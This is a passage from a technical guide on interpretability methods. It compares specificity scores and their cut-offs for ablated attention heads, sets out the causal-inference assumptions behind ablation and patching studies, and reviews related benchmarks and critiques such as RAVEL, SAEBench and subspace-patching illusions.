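Mechanistic Validity gives cut-offs for specificity on several pages, and they are inconsistent. The page with the script counts a share above 0.8 as specialised and a share below 0.5 as a sign that the component serves several behaviours. The *Internal Validity* page uses a ratio of effects, each first divided by the intact model's performance on the task. The *External Validity* page uses a ratio of undivided effects. The *Construct Validity* page uses the difference divided by the on-task value, which equals $1 - 1/r$, and applies it to a circuit's faithfulness (how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own) instead of to the effect of ablating it.

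| Page | Cut-off as stated | As a ratio | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE* | Share above 0.8 is specialised | 4 | 0.80 |
| *Internal Validity* | Ratio above 1 passes | 1 | 0.50 |
| *Internal Validity* | Ratio above 3 is strong | 3 | 0.75 |
| *Selectivity* | Ratio of at least 2 passes | 2 | 0.67 |
| *External Validity* | Ratio above 3 passes | 3 | 0.75 |
| *External Validity* | Ratio above 5 is high | 5 | 0.83 |
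| *Construct Validity* | Relative difference above 0.5 is strong | 2 | 0.67 |

For example, a head with effects of 1.0 and 0.4 on two tasks that the model performs equally well has a ratio of 2.5 and a share of 0.71. It passes the test in *Internal Validity*, with "moderate" specificity, and the test in *Selectivity*, but fails the one in *External Validity*. If ablation effects are substituted for faithfulness, *Construct Validity* rates the head "strong". The script's page gives it no label because its share falls between 0.5 and 0.8.

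The lower cut-off on the script's page can also give a misleading label. A head with effects of 0.1 on IOI and 0.9 on SVA has a share of 0.10, so the page would class it as serving several behaviours, though it looks more like a specialist for the control task. *Internal Validity* puts ratios below 1 in a separate class called "inverted", which seems the better label.

None of these cut-offs comes with a calibration against components whose role is already known. *Internal Validity* lists published figures for other criteria, but for specificity it notes only that no published circuit paper reports a formal ratio against a related task. A share of 0.8 may not be a strict cut-off. Suppose the effects of unremarkable heads on two tasks are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. The share is then equally likely to take any value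 between 0 and 1, so one head in five exceeds 0.8 by chance. The actual proportion depends on the model and the tasks, and a researcher can measure it by computing the share for randomly chosen heads.

### Quirke's ablation screen

A related score comes from Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. He studied three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) and six kinds of prompt: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times and factual recall. Each kind had 25 prompts. He zeroed one head at a time at every token position and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. A head's selectivity for a kind of prompt is the damage to that kind minus the largest damage to any of the other five:

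$$\text{selectivity}(h) = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \ne \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

He ranked the heads by this score and combined the best ones into sets of up to five. He classed the five-head set as cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type. Two sets damaged the target but had broader side effects, and three failed.

Converting his figures into the other two forms gives mixed results. The table shows five of the 18 sets, with damage in nats (natural-log units).

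| Heads selected for | Target damage | Largest control damage | Difference | Ratio | Share | Quirke's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock times, Qwen | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.39 | 3.86 | 0.79 | Clean |
| Dates, Llama | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.49 | 1.67 | 0.63 | Clean |
| Digits, Mistral | 0.543 | 0.240 | 0.30 | 2.26 | 0.69 | Broad |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 33 | 0.97 | Clean |
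| Facts, Mistral | 0.288 | −0.028 | 0.32 | −10 | 1.11 | Clean |

Qwen's clock-time heads are the most selective of all 18 sets when measured by difference. Their share of 0.79 is just below the cut-off of 0.8, and eight other sets have a higher ratio. Llama's arithmetic heads have a ratio of 33 because their control damage is nearly zero. Ablating them lowers the probability of the right answer by only about 15%, compared with about 85% for Qwen's clock-time heads.

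No single cut-off on the ratio, the difference or the share reproduces Quirke's verdicts. Quirke counts Llama's date heads as clean at a ratio of 1.67 but Mistral's digit heads as broad at 2.26. Mistral's digit heads also have a larger difference than Llama's arithmetic heads, which count as clean. Three of the 13 clean sets have a share below 0.8, but Quirke compares the target with the worst of five controls, which is a harder test than the script's comparison with one control.

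### The mix of prompts

The score depends on the mix of prompts because the ATE does. The SVA head from the earlier example has an effect of 0.9 on long-distance prompts and none on adjacent ones. Suppose SVA is now the target task and the head's effect on the control task is 0.1.

| Long-distance prompts in the SVA set | On-task effect | Difference | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 | 0.80 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
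| One third | 0.3 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| One tenth | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

On the script's page, the same head counts as specialised with the first set of prompts but as serving several behaviours with the last. Researchers can avoid this by computing the score separately for each input group. Here the share is 0.90 for long-distance prompts and 0 for adjacent ones, which supports a claim about long-distance agreement but not about agreement in general. A researcher who needs a single figure should state the mix of inputs and explain why it represents the task. The same applies to the control task, because its average also depends on its mix of inputs.

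### Negative, cancelling and very small effects

The share can be read as a proportion between 0 and 1 only if both effects are positive. The table shows what happens when they aren't both positive and when they are too small to matter.

| Case | On-task effect | Off-task effect | Difference | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the target, hurts the control | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |
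| Hurts both | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Does almost nothing | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Off-task effects cancel | 0.5 | Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 0.5 | Undefined | 1.0 |

In the first row, the negative off-task effect makes the denominator smaller than the numerator, so the share exceeds 1. If the off-task effect were −0.4, the share would be undefined, and at −0.5 it would be −4. The head does different things on the two tasks, and the difference of 0.7 reflects that. One could take absolute values first, as Mechanistic Validity's selectivity ratio does. The share is then 0.57 and always stays between 0 and 1, but it no longer shows that the head helps on one task and hurts on the other. It's better to report both effects with their signs and use the difference. In practice, two of Quirke's 18 sets have a share above 1 because their largest control damage is slightly negative.

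The share in the second row, by contrast, looks normal at 0.8, but only because both effects are negative and the minus signs cancel. Ablating the head would improve performance on both tasks. The researcher should therefore check that the on-task effect is positive before computing a share or a ratio.

A head that does almost nothing can also score well, as in the third row. *Internal Validity* has a separate test that would exclude it, which requires a component to account for more than 10% of performance on the target task and a random component of the same size to account for less than 5%. These cut-offs are as uncalibrated as the others, but it makes sense to require a clear effect on the target task before asking how specific that effect is.

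In the last row, the average off-task effect is zero even though the head affects every control prompt. This could happen if the head raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 0.5 whatever the subject. It would then favor the correct verb on plural prompts and the wrong verb on singular ones by the same amount. These effects cancel in a balanced SVA set, so the share is 1.0, as if the head had no effect off-task. Splitting the control task by grammatical number shows both effects.

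A researcher who doesn't know which feature to split by can still look for cancellation by averaging the absolute values of the individual effects. In this example the average is 0.5, the same as the on-task effect. This average needs a baseline because it is above zero whenever effects vary. For example, if a head's individual effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average absolute value is 0.24, which means little if random heads have about the same average.

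The ratio is unstable when the off-task effect is very small, even if both effects are positive. With an on-task effect of 0.9, off-task effects of 0.10 and 0.02 give ratios of 9 and 45, while the difference rises only from 0.80 to 0.88 and the share from 0.90 to 0.98. Mechanistic Validity recommends computing the ratio at the weakest intervention that has a noticeable effect, such as a partial ablation, which makes the problem worse because the effects are smallest there. If the off-task effect is indistinguishable from zero, the researcher can give a lower limit for the ratio instead of an estimate.

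### Effects on different scales

Suppose ablating a head lowers the average logit difference by 1.8 on IOI, where the intact model averages 3.6, and by 0.6 on SVA, where it averages 0.8. Suppose also that the effects of ablating random heads average zero on both tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on IOI and 0.1 on SVA.

| Scale | Effect on IOI | Effect on SVA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
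| Fraction of intact performance | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviations of random heads' effects | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |

The head appears specific to IOI on the first scale, more important for SVA on the second, and equally unusual on both tasks on the third. All three readings are valid. The first scale measures how much the head adds to the answer, the second how much of the model's margin depends on the head, and the third whether the head has an unusual effect compared with other heads.

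Of the pages with cut-offs, only *Internal Validity* explicitly divides ablation effects by baseline performance. The script's formula uses raw logit differences, so the same head could pass on one page and fail on another even with identical cut-offs. *External Validity* suggests the third scale for judging the size of an effect, though not for its selectivity ratio. A sensible default is to compute the score from raw logit differences and print each task's intact performance beside it, so that readers can convert between scales. Researchers who do divide should divide the averages, not each prompt's values, as with the IOI circuit's scores earlier.

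The choice of output measure can also change whether an effect looks specific. Measured by log-probability, Quirke's five arithmetic heads in Qwen looked specific to arithmetic, with damage of 0.364 on arithmetic and 0.051 on the controls, a ratio of 7.1. He then tested exact answers on a larger set of 120 arithmetic prompts. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on the controls, mostly on clock times, so he concluded that the damage to exact answers was not specific to arithmetic. For Llama's digit heads, accuracy fell by 7.5 points on the target and by at most 2.5 points on the controls.

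### Several control tasks

With more than one control task, the researcher has to choose between the average off-task effect and the largest. Suppose a head's effect is 1.0 on the target and 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.9 on four controls. The average off-task effect is 0.25, which gives a share of 0.80, while the largest is 0.9, which gives a share of 0.53. If the claim is that the head affects only the target among the tasks tested, the largest effect is the relevant one. Each irrelevant control added would lower the average and make the head look more specific.

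However, the largest of several estimates is biased upwards. If a head has no effect on any of five controls and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.11, the largest estimate will be about 0.13 on average. With 45 controls, it will be about 0.24. One remedy is to find the worst control using half of the prompts and measure the effect on it using the other half.

Another option is to test the difference between the target and each control separately. The researcher can claim that the on-task effect exceeds every off-task effect only if all the differences are significant. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because each added control makes the claim harder to establish. Whichever summary the researcher chooses, reporting the effect on every control takes one line per task and lets readers calculate the other summaries.

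### An interval for the score

Both effects are estimates, so the score needs an interval too. To get one with the bootstrap, the researcher resamples the target and control prompts separately, recomputes the score a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should resample whole templates. Mechanistic Validity suggests a variant that uses 100 random subsets, each with half of the prompts. If no prompt appears twice in a subset, the spread of an average across subsets is about right, but with only 100 subsets, each end of a 95% interval depends on two or three values.

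Suppose the head's effect averages 0.9 on 30 long-distance SVA prompts and 0.1 on 30 control prompts, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.3. If the averages are roughly normal, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 0.56 to 1.04 for the difference and 0.80 to 1.01 for the share. The share can exceed 1 because the off-task effect is negative in about 3% of the bootstrap samples.

Those samples distort the interval for the ratio. When the off-task effect is negative and close to zero, the ratio is a large negative number. A program would sort it to the bottom, making the lower end of the interval negative, even though the head looks most specific in those samples. In a correct analysis, the interval starts at about 4.1 and has no upper limit.

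To test a particular cut-off $k$ for the ratio, the researcher can avoid division altogether. For positive effects, $r > k$ is the same as

$$\tau_{\text{on}} - k\,\tau_{\text{off}} > 0$$

For a cut-off share of 0.8, $k$ is 4. The estimate is $0.9 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ and its standard error is about 0.245, so the interval only just excludes zero. With 30 prompts per task, a head with a share of 0.90 therefore barely passes the 0.8 cut-off. Most of the uncertainty comes from the off-task effect, because the test multiplies its error by four. Adding prompts to the control task would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding them to the target task.

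### Cause, isolation and probe damage

Other benchmarks combine on-target and off-target effects differently. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether researchers can find the part of a model's internal state that represents one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city. For example, they ran the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced the candidate part with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The cause score is the proportion of cases in which the model's answer changes to the correct answer for the other city, here "Asia". The isolation score is the proportion in which answers about other attributes stay the same, such as "French" for the language spoken in Paris. The final score is the average of the two.

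An intervention must produce a particular new answer to raise the cause score, so damaging the model isn't enough. Averaging the cause and isolation scores also avoids dividing by small numbers. But an intervention that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and, on prompts that the model answers correctly, an isolation score of 1, so its average is 50%. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on new entities with Llama 2 7B. One used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Replacing the entire state scored 40.5%, the sparse autoencoder's features 48.6% and the best method 60.1%. The features therefore scored slightly worse than changing nothing, and readers can interpret that result only by looking at the two scores separately.

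*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this test in a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders and adds one based on ablation, targeted probe perturbation. It uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise a category, such as a profession, from the model's internal state. The researcher sets the features most relevant to one profession to zero, then subtracts the average accuracy loss of the other professions' probes from the accuracy loss of that profession's own probe. This is a difference score like Quirke's, but it uses the average control instead of the worst one. The score measures changes in the probes' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model itself uses the features. A low score can mean either that the features capture only part of the category or that they also affect other categories.

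In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran both measures five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. With 50 ablated features, targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two autoencoders would need to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average score itself, for one run of each to distinguish them reliably. The average of cause and isolation was much more stable, with a mean of 0.706 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The cause score alone had a standard deviation of 0.019, so the isolation score must have moved in the opposite direction by almost the same amount. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that intervening on a larger part of the state usually raises cause and lowers isolation.

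A score can have low noise and still not be valid. With 500 ablated features, targeted probe perturbation was fairly repeatable, but its score fell as the autoencoders were trained more. Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. With 10 ablated features, the rank correlation between the score and how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features was −0.03. He advises against using the score to compare autoencoders. His results don't show that the same subtraction fails for attention heads, where the outcome is the model's own answer. But researchers could check the specificity share and its cut-offs in the same way, using compiled models such as the Tracr example above, where they know in advance what each component does.

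## Which causal assumptions hold inside a network

Subtracting one column of logit differences from another always gives a number. Statisticians call that number a causal effect only under certain assumptions, which textbooks usually explain with patients or pupils. In an ablation study, some of these assumptions hold by design, some need a check and one changes its meaning. (Consistency, the assumption that a treatment has only one version, came up earlier with the choice of replacement value.)

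### Assignment

Doctors may prescribe a drug mainly to their sickest patients. If those patients die more often than others, the difference reflects how ill they were as well as what the drug did. Unconfoundedness rules this out. Lin and Liu define it as independence between the potential outcomes and the treatment assignment, given the observed features. With $T$ for the treatment a unit receives and $X$ for its features, the condition is

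$$(Y(1), Y(0)) \perp T \mid X$$

An ablation study meets this condition by design. Every prompt runs both with and without the ablation, so no feature of a prompt can influence whether it gets the ablation.

Studies that only observe a network lack this protection. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) discusses a layer whose activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode something that affects both the activations and the refusal. Overwriting the activations distinguishes these cases, because the researcher then sets their values instead of the earlier layer.

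The remaining risk is an implementation error. The researcher should check that each prompt appears in both the intact and ablated columns with the same tokens and the same pair of answers, and should repeat a few intact runs after the last ablated one. If their logit differences have changed, part of the ablation code is still active.

### Interference between prompts

The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) requires that one unit's treatment not affect another unit's outcome. Vaccination can violate it, because vaccinating one child also protects the child's classmates. In an ablation study the units are prompts, and a language model normally meets the assumption. Software often runs dozens of prompts together in a batch to save time, but each attention head takes input only from tokens in the same prompt.

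Mean ablation can break the assumption if the software computes the mean over the prompts in each batch. For example, the earlier SVA head shifts the logit difference by 1.8 towards "are" on plural prompts and by 1.8 towards "is" on singular ones.

| Prompts in the batch | Mean shift towards "are" | Effect on a plural prompt | Effect on a singular prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 plural, 5 singular | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
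| 8 plural, 2 singular | 1.08 | 0.72 | 2.88 |

The same plural prompt has an effect of 1.8 in one batch and 0.72 in the other, so its $Y(0)$ depends on the other prompts in its batch. Using a stored mean from a separate set of prompts avoids this because the replacement is constant. Resample ablation has the same problem if the software draws replacements from the batch, and the researcher can solve it by fixing the draws in advance.

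Another exception can occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Some designs limit how many tokens from a batch each expert can process, and tokens over the limit skip that expert. Whether a token reaches the expert it was assigned to can then depend on the other prompts in the batch. Ablating a head in every prompt may change how many tokens are sent to each expert, so one prompt's result may depend on the ablation in the others. GPT-2 Small has no experts, and many mixture-of-experts models have no such limit during inference.

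A researcher can test for interference by running a few prompts alone and then in two different batches, with the component intact and with it ablated. Within each condition, a prompt's logits should match across runs apart from rounding. If they don't, running one prompt at a time removes the interference. Researchers in fields where units can't be isolated have to do more work. Gelman (2026), in *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, argues that serious applied research now models such spillovers directly instead of trying to show that they don't matter.

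### Other components are not other units

Ablating a head in layer 7 changes the input to every component in the layers above it. Those components belong to the same prompt's run and lie on the path from the treatment to the outcome, so these changes are not interference between separate units. Similarly, a blood-pressure drug may work partly through the kidneys, and that part counts toward the drug's effect on the patient. The head's total effect therefore includes everything that later components do differently without it, including any self-repair.

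Interference does arise if the components themselves are the units. Suppose a researcher tests whether late heads matter more than early ones by treating the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small as units and ablating half of them at once. Each head's measured effect then depends on which other heads are ablated. Ablating one head at a time avoids this.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control* treats "collateral disruption" of downstream components as a possible confound. This is an unusual use of the word, since a confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, and here only the researcher influences the treatment. The concern is still reasonable, because a replacement value may disrupt later components in ways that losing the head's information would not. The page recommends comparing mean, zero and resample ablation, and counts the problem as ruled out if all three do comparable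 damage. Such agreement is some evidence against the problem but doesn't rule it out, because all three methods can cause spoofing.

According to the same page, ablating the component alone should also do as much damage as ablating its whole circuit. Almost any single head in the 26-head IOI circuit would probably fail this test, even if the published account of the circuit were entirely correct.

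### Positivity and unusual states

In a clinical study, positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving either treatment:

$$0 < P(T = 1 \mid X = x) < 1$$

Positivity requires that every kind of subject have some chance of being treated and of being left untreated. If surgeons never operate on patients over 80, the data can't show what surgery would do for them. An ablation study literally meets this condition, because a researcher can switch off a head on any prompt. But positivity exists to prevent conclusions about situations that never occur, and an ablated network may be in such a situation. Applying positivity to a network therefore means asking whether the ablated state resembles any state that ordinary input produces.

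The earlier SVA head shows why this matters. Its output always signals either singular or plural, so no prompt produces the balanced mean of zero. If later components respond in proportion to the signal, using a value halfway between the two normal ones isn't a problem. Otherwise, the result partly reflects how those components respond to an input that training did not prepare them for.

Values that are each normal alone can also be abnormal in combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a pair of activations always stays within a circle of radius 1 on ordinary prompts. One prompt produces $(1, 0)$ and another produces $(0, 1)$. Taking the first number from the first prompt and the second number from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) from the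 centre, outside the circle. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind leaves the normal region for almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in real models with three kinds of intervention: shifting activations along an average difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned part of the activation between prompts. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. None of the three was a plain head ablation, so the size of the shift that head ablation causes still has to be measured. They stress that such a shift does not by itself make a method's conclusions wrong.

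Some shifts are harmless. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps the displacement $v$ to zero, the displaced state $h + v$ has the same result as the original state $h$:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

A displacement is harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use, or if it changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether it matters depends on the researcher's claim. A displacement that doesn't change the model's answer cannot mislead a researcher about that answer, but it may mislead one who wants to explain an intermediate layer.

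For an ablated head, the researcher can record the residual stream just after the head's layer on several hundred ordinary prompts and measure how far each state is from its nearest neighbour. The ablated states should be about as close to their nearest ordinary states as the ordinary states are to each other. This check is rough because distance gives equal weight to directions that barely affect later layers and directions that affect them strongly, so it may not reflect how much the ablation disrupts those layers.

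Grant and colleagues propose an extra training objective that keeps altered states closer to natural ones. It suits interventions learned through training, but a fixed replacement value has nothing to train. A researcher who ablates a head could instead replace its output with one the head produced on a similar prompt. However, an output from the wrong prompt can cause spoofing. Researchers must often choose between an unusual value that carries no information and a normal value that carries false information, so there is good reason to report results for both.

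### A route that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an unusual state can lead to a wrong explanation. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only part of a component's activation, for example its value along one direction, with the corresponding part from another prompt. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

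$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Unit $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Unit $h_1$ also varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit $h_2$ is connected to the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input. The table shows the results of running the network on $x = 1$ and patching in values from a run on $x = 5$.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
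|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone does not change the output. Patching along the diagonal between them changes it to exactly 5, as if that direction carried the input. This happens because the two runs differ in $h_1$, and patching along the diagonal turns part of that difference into a change in $h_2$, which is never active on real inputs.

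They found a similar pattern for IOI in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for the signal that marks which of the two names comes first. They searched the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. For each patch, they measured the fraction of the logit difference it removed, where 100% makes the two names equally likely on average. They then removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched again.

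| What they patched | Logit difference removed | After removing the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the single direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the signal. A search can exploit many disconnected directions in the MLP because at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space have no effect on its output.

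Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries the input. After they remove its disconnected part, patching gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects $h_3$.

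That figure depends on how one scales the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define a patch for a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The same calculation for the misleading diagonal gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. Neither version of the test can pick out $h_3$ as the better direction, so Wu and colleagues' objection stands for this network. The test fails here because the network has only one output and therefore only one connected direction, which both remainders share. The MLP in GPT-2 Small has 768 outputs, so the test can separate directions there. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden units swaps the directions' roles.

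Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 Small weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own study of another model, so they conclude that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit difference is a better measure in this case. If several components share a signal, patching one of them can remove half of the logit difference without changing the answer, but patching three such components together would change it.

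Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed case as interesting hidden structure. That seems fair if the aim is to learn what a network could do. But a claim about how the network normally completes IOI sentences depends heavily on whether the route is ever active on normal prompts.

This problem is less likely when researchers ablate a whole head, because they don't search for a direction inside it. Researchers who ablate only part of a component should also ablate the whole component. A part with a much larger effect than the whole is a warning sign. The part may use a dormant route, or the component may contain two signals that normally cancel.

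### From the sampled prompts to the task

An average effect and its confidence interval apply only to the source the prompts were sampled from. There is no list of all IOI sentences to sample from, so an effect reported "on IOI" is an effect on a particular set of templates or a particular corpus.

Filtering the prompts changes the source too. In the four-prompt SVA example, the intact logit differences were 3.0, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9, and the average effect was 0.75. If a researcher kept only the prompts the model answers most confidently, say those with an intact logit difference above 2.5, only the two adjacent prompts would remain, and their average effect is zero. Because the individual effect is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, selecting prompts by $Y(1)$ partly selects them by their effect.

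Transportability is the theory in causal inference of when an effect measured in one setting applies in another. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted it yet. Conditional effects help because a researcher can reweight them for a new source, as in the earlier worked example, if the effect within each group is the same in both sources. The head with effects of 0.9 on long-distance prompts and 0.0 on adjacent ones should average 0.45 on a corpus where half the prompts are long-distance. If a fresh sample from that corpus gives 0.2 with a narrow interval, the sources differ in more than their mix of distances. Reweighting also can't estimate the effect for a group missing from the original sample, such as prompts with 15 intervening words.

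### What researchers disclose

Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to state the assumptions behind it. In the ten-paper audit mentioned earlier, a single coder found that six papers discussed such assumptions in part and four did not state them. None tested an assumption in a way that could have falsified it, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation measure, such as the faithfulness of a circuit, as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three others did so with caveats. The remaining two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, critiqued existing methods.

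The extension to 30 papers is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Two coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They recorded no dedicated assumptions section in any paper, but an abstract would rarely show whether the paper has one. They agreed on how much each paper disclosed in only 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They differed over whether informal remarks about limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may also have been unclear. Either 19 or 26 papers substitute a validation measure for an assumption, depending on how one resolves the disagreements. Lin and Liu rest their case on the logic of causal claims rather than these counts, which seems right.

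They propose five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the causal effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

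For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the output measure captures the property of interest. A modest claim needs less. For example, "Ablating this head lowers the logit difference by 0.9 on these prompts" can be true even if other heads also contribute. Claiming to have found the whole mechanism does require the first assumption.

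Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify, for each claim, the estimand (the exact quantity they want to know), the class of interventions, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Under their scheme, an ablation supports a claim about how the intervention changes behaviour on the tested prompts. It does not show that the component is the only mechanism, or that the result holds for every prompt of the same type.

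Joshi and colleagues also apply Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions about association below questions about intervention, and those below counterfactual questions about a single case. They place ablation on the middle rung and argue that a claim about what would have happened on one prompt requires a further model of what stays fixed. Such a model is clearly needed for a patient, whose unmeasured traits affect the outcome, but requiring one seems too cautious for the effect of an ablation on a single prompt. Their own formula for necessity compares the output on one prompt with and without the component, which is what the paired runs measure. The requirement does apply to broader counterfactuals, such as what the network would have output if it had never learned to track whether the subject is singular or plural.

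In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports, for example when a paper reports patching results by saying that a head "encodes" something. The figure falls to 47% under a more lenient reading of conventional phrases. A language model made the main annotations with human oversight, and the annotations did not account for hedges such as "may encode". Joshi and colleagues warn against using the result to call the underlying findings unreliable.

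### A disclosure statement for one head

The following statement is for an invented head, head 4 in layer 7 of a 12-layer model. The effects come from the earlier SVA example, and the check results are also invented.

The study's causal claim is that replacing the head's output at the final position with a stored average lowers the mean logit difference by 0.9 on long-distance SVA prompts (95% interval 0.68 to 1.12) and by 0.0 on adjacent ones (−0.08 to 0.08). The identification strategy is to run every prompt with and without the replacement. The study does not claim that distance itself causes the difference between the groups, or that only this head supports agreement.

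| Assumption | Reasons and evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing about a prompt decides its condition | All 90 prompts ran both intact and ablated. Ten intact runs repeated at the end gave the same logits. | The effects are invalid, and the runs need repeating. |
| 2. Prompts don't affect one another | The average comes from 500 other prompts, half singular and half plural. Logits from single and batched runs agree to within 0.001. | The effects apply only to the batches used. |
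| 3. The result doesn't depend on the type of ablation | Zero ablation gives 1.0 on long-distance prompts and 0.1 on adjacent ones. | The claim covers mean ablation only. |
| 4. The ablated states resemble ordinary ones | The median distance to the nearest ordinary state is 1.1 times the median for ordinary states. Small shifts in sensitive directions remain possible. | Part of the 0.9 may reflect an unusual state instead of lost information. |
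| 5. The logit difference captures agreement | The log-probability of the right verb falls by 0.4 on long-distance prompts and hardly changes on adjacent ones. | The claim covers only the choice between the two verb forms. |
| 6. The prompts represent their source | Each prompt uses a different template, drawn at random from a list of 400. No corpus sentences were tested. | An effect near zero on corpus sentences would limit the claim to the templates. |

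## When other components compensate or interact

An ablation measures what the model loses when one component is removed and all later components can still respond. If a later component compensates for part of the loss, the measured effect is smaller than the ablated component's contribution. The measured effect is also smaller when two components do the same job, because removing either one leaves the other in place. A specificity score built from such effects may therefore show where the model has a substitute for the component rather than where the component contributes.

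### Total, direct and indirect effects

An attention head A can affect the output directly and through a later head B. These are A's direct and indirect effects, and its total effect includes both. The table gives invented logit differences for four runs on the same prompt.

| Run | A adds | B adds | Everything else adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
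| A ablated, B held at its normal output | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A ablated, B free to respond | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A running, B set to its output after the ablation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the three effects by comparing runs like these. With the signs arranged so that a positive effect means the head helps, they are:

$$\text{direct} = 3.5 - 1.5 = 2.0, \qquad \text{indirect} = 3.5 - 5.0 = -1.5, \qquad \text{total} = 3.5 - 3.0 = 0.5$$

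The third run is an ordinary ablation, so it gives only the total effect. That effect is 0.5 because head A adds 2.0, but head B adds 1.5 more than usual when A is removed.

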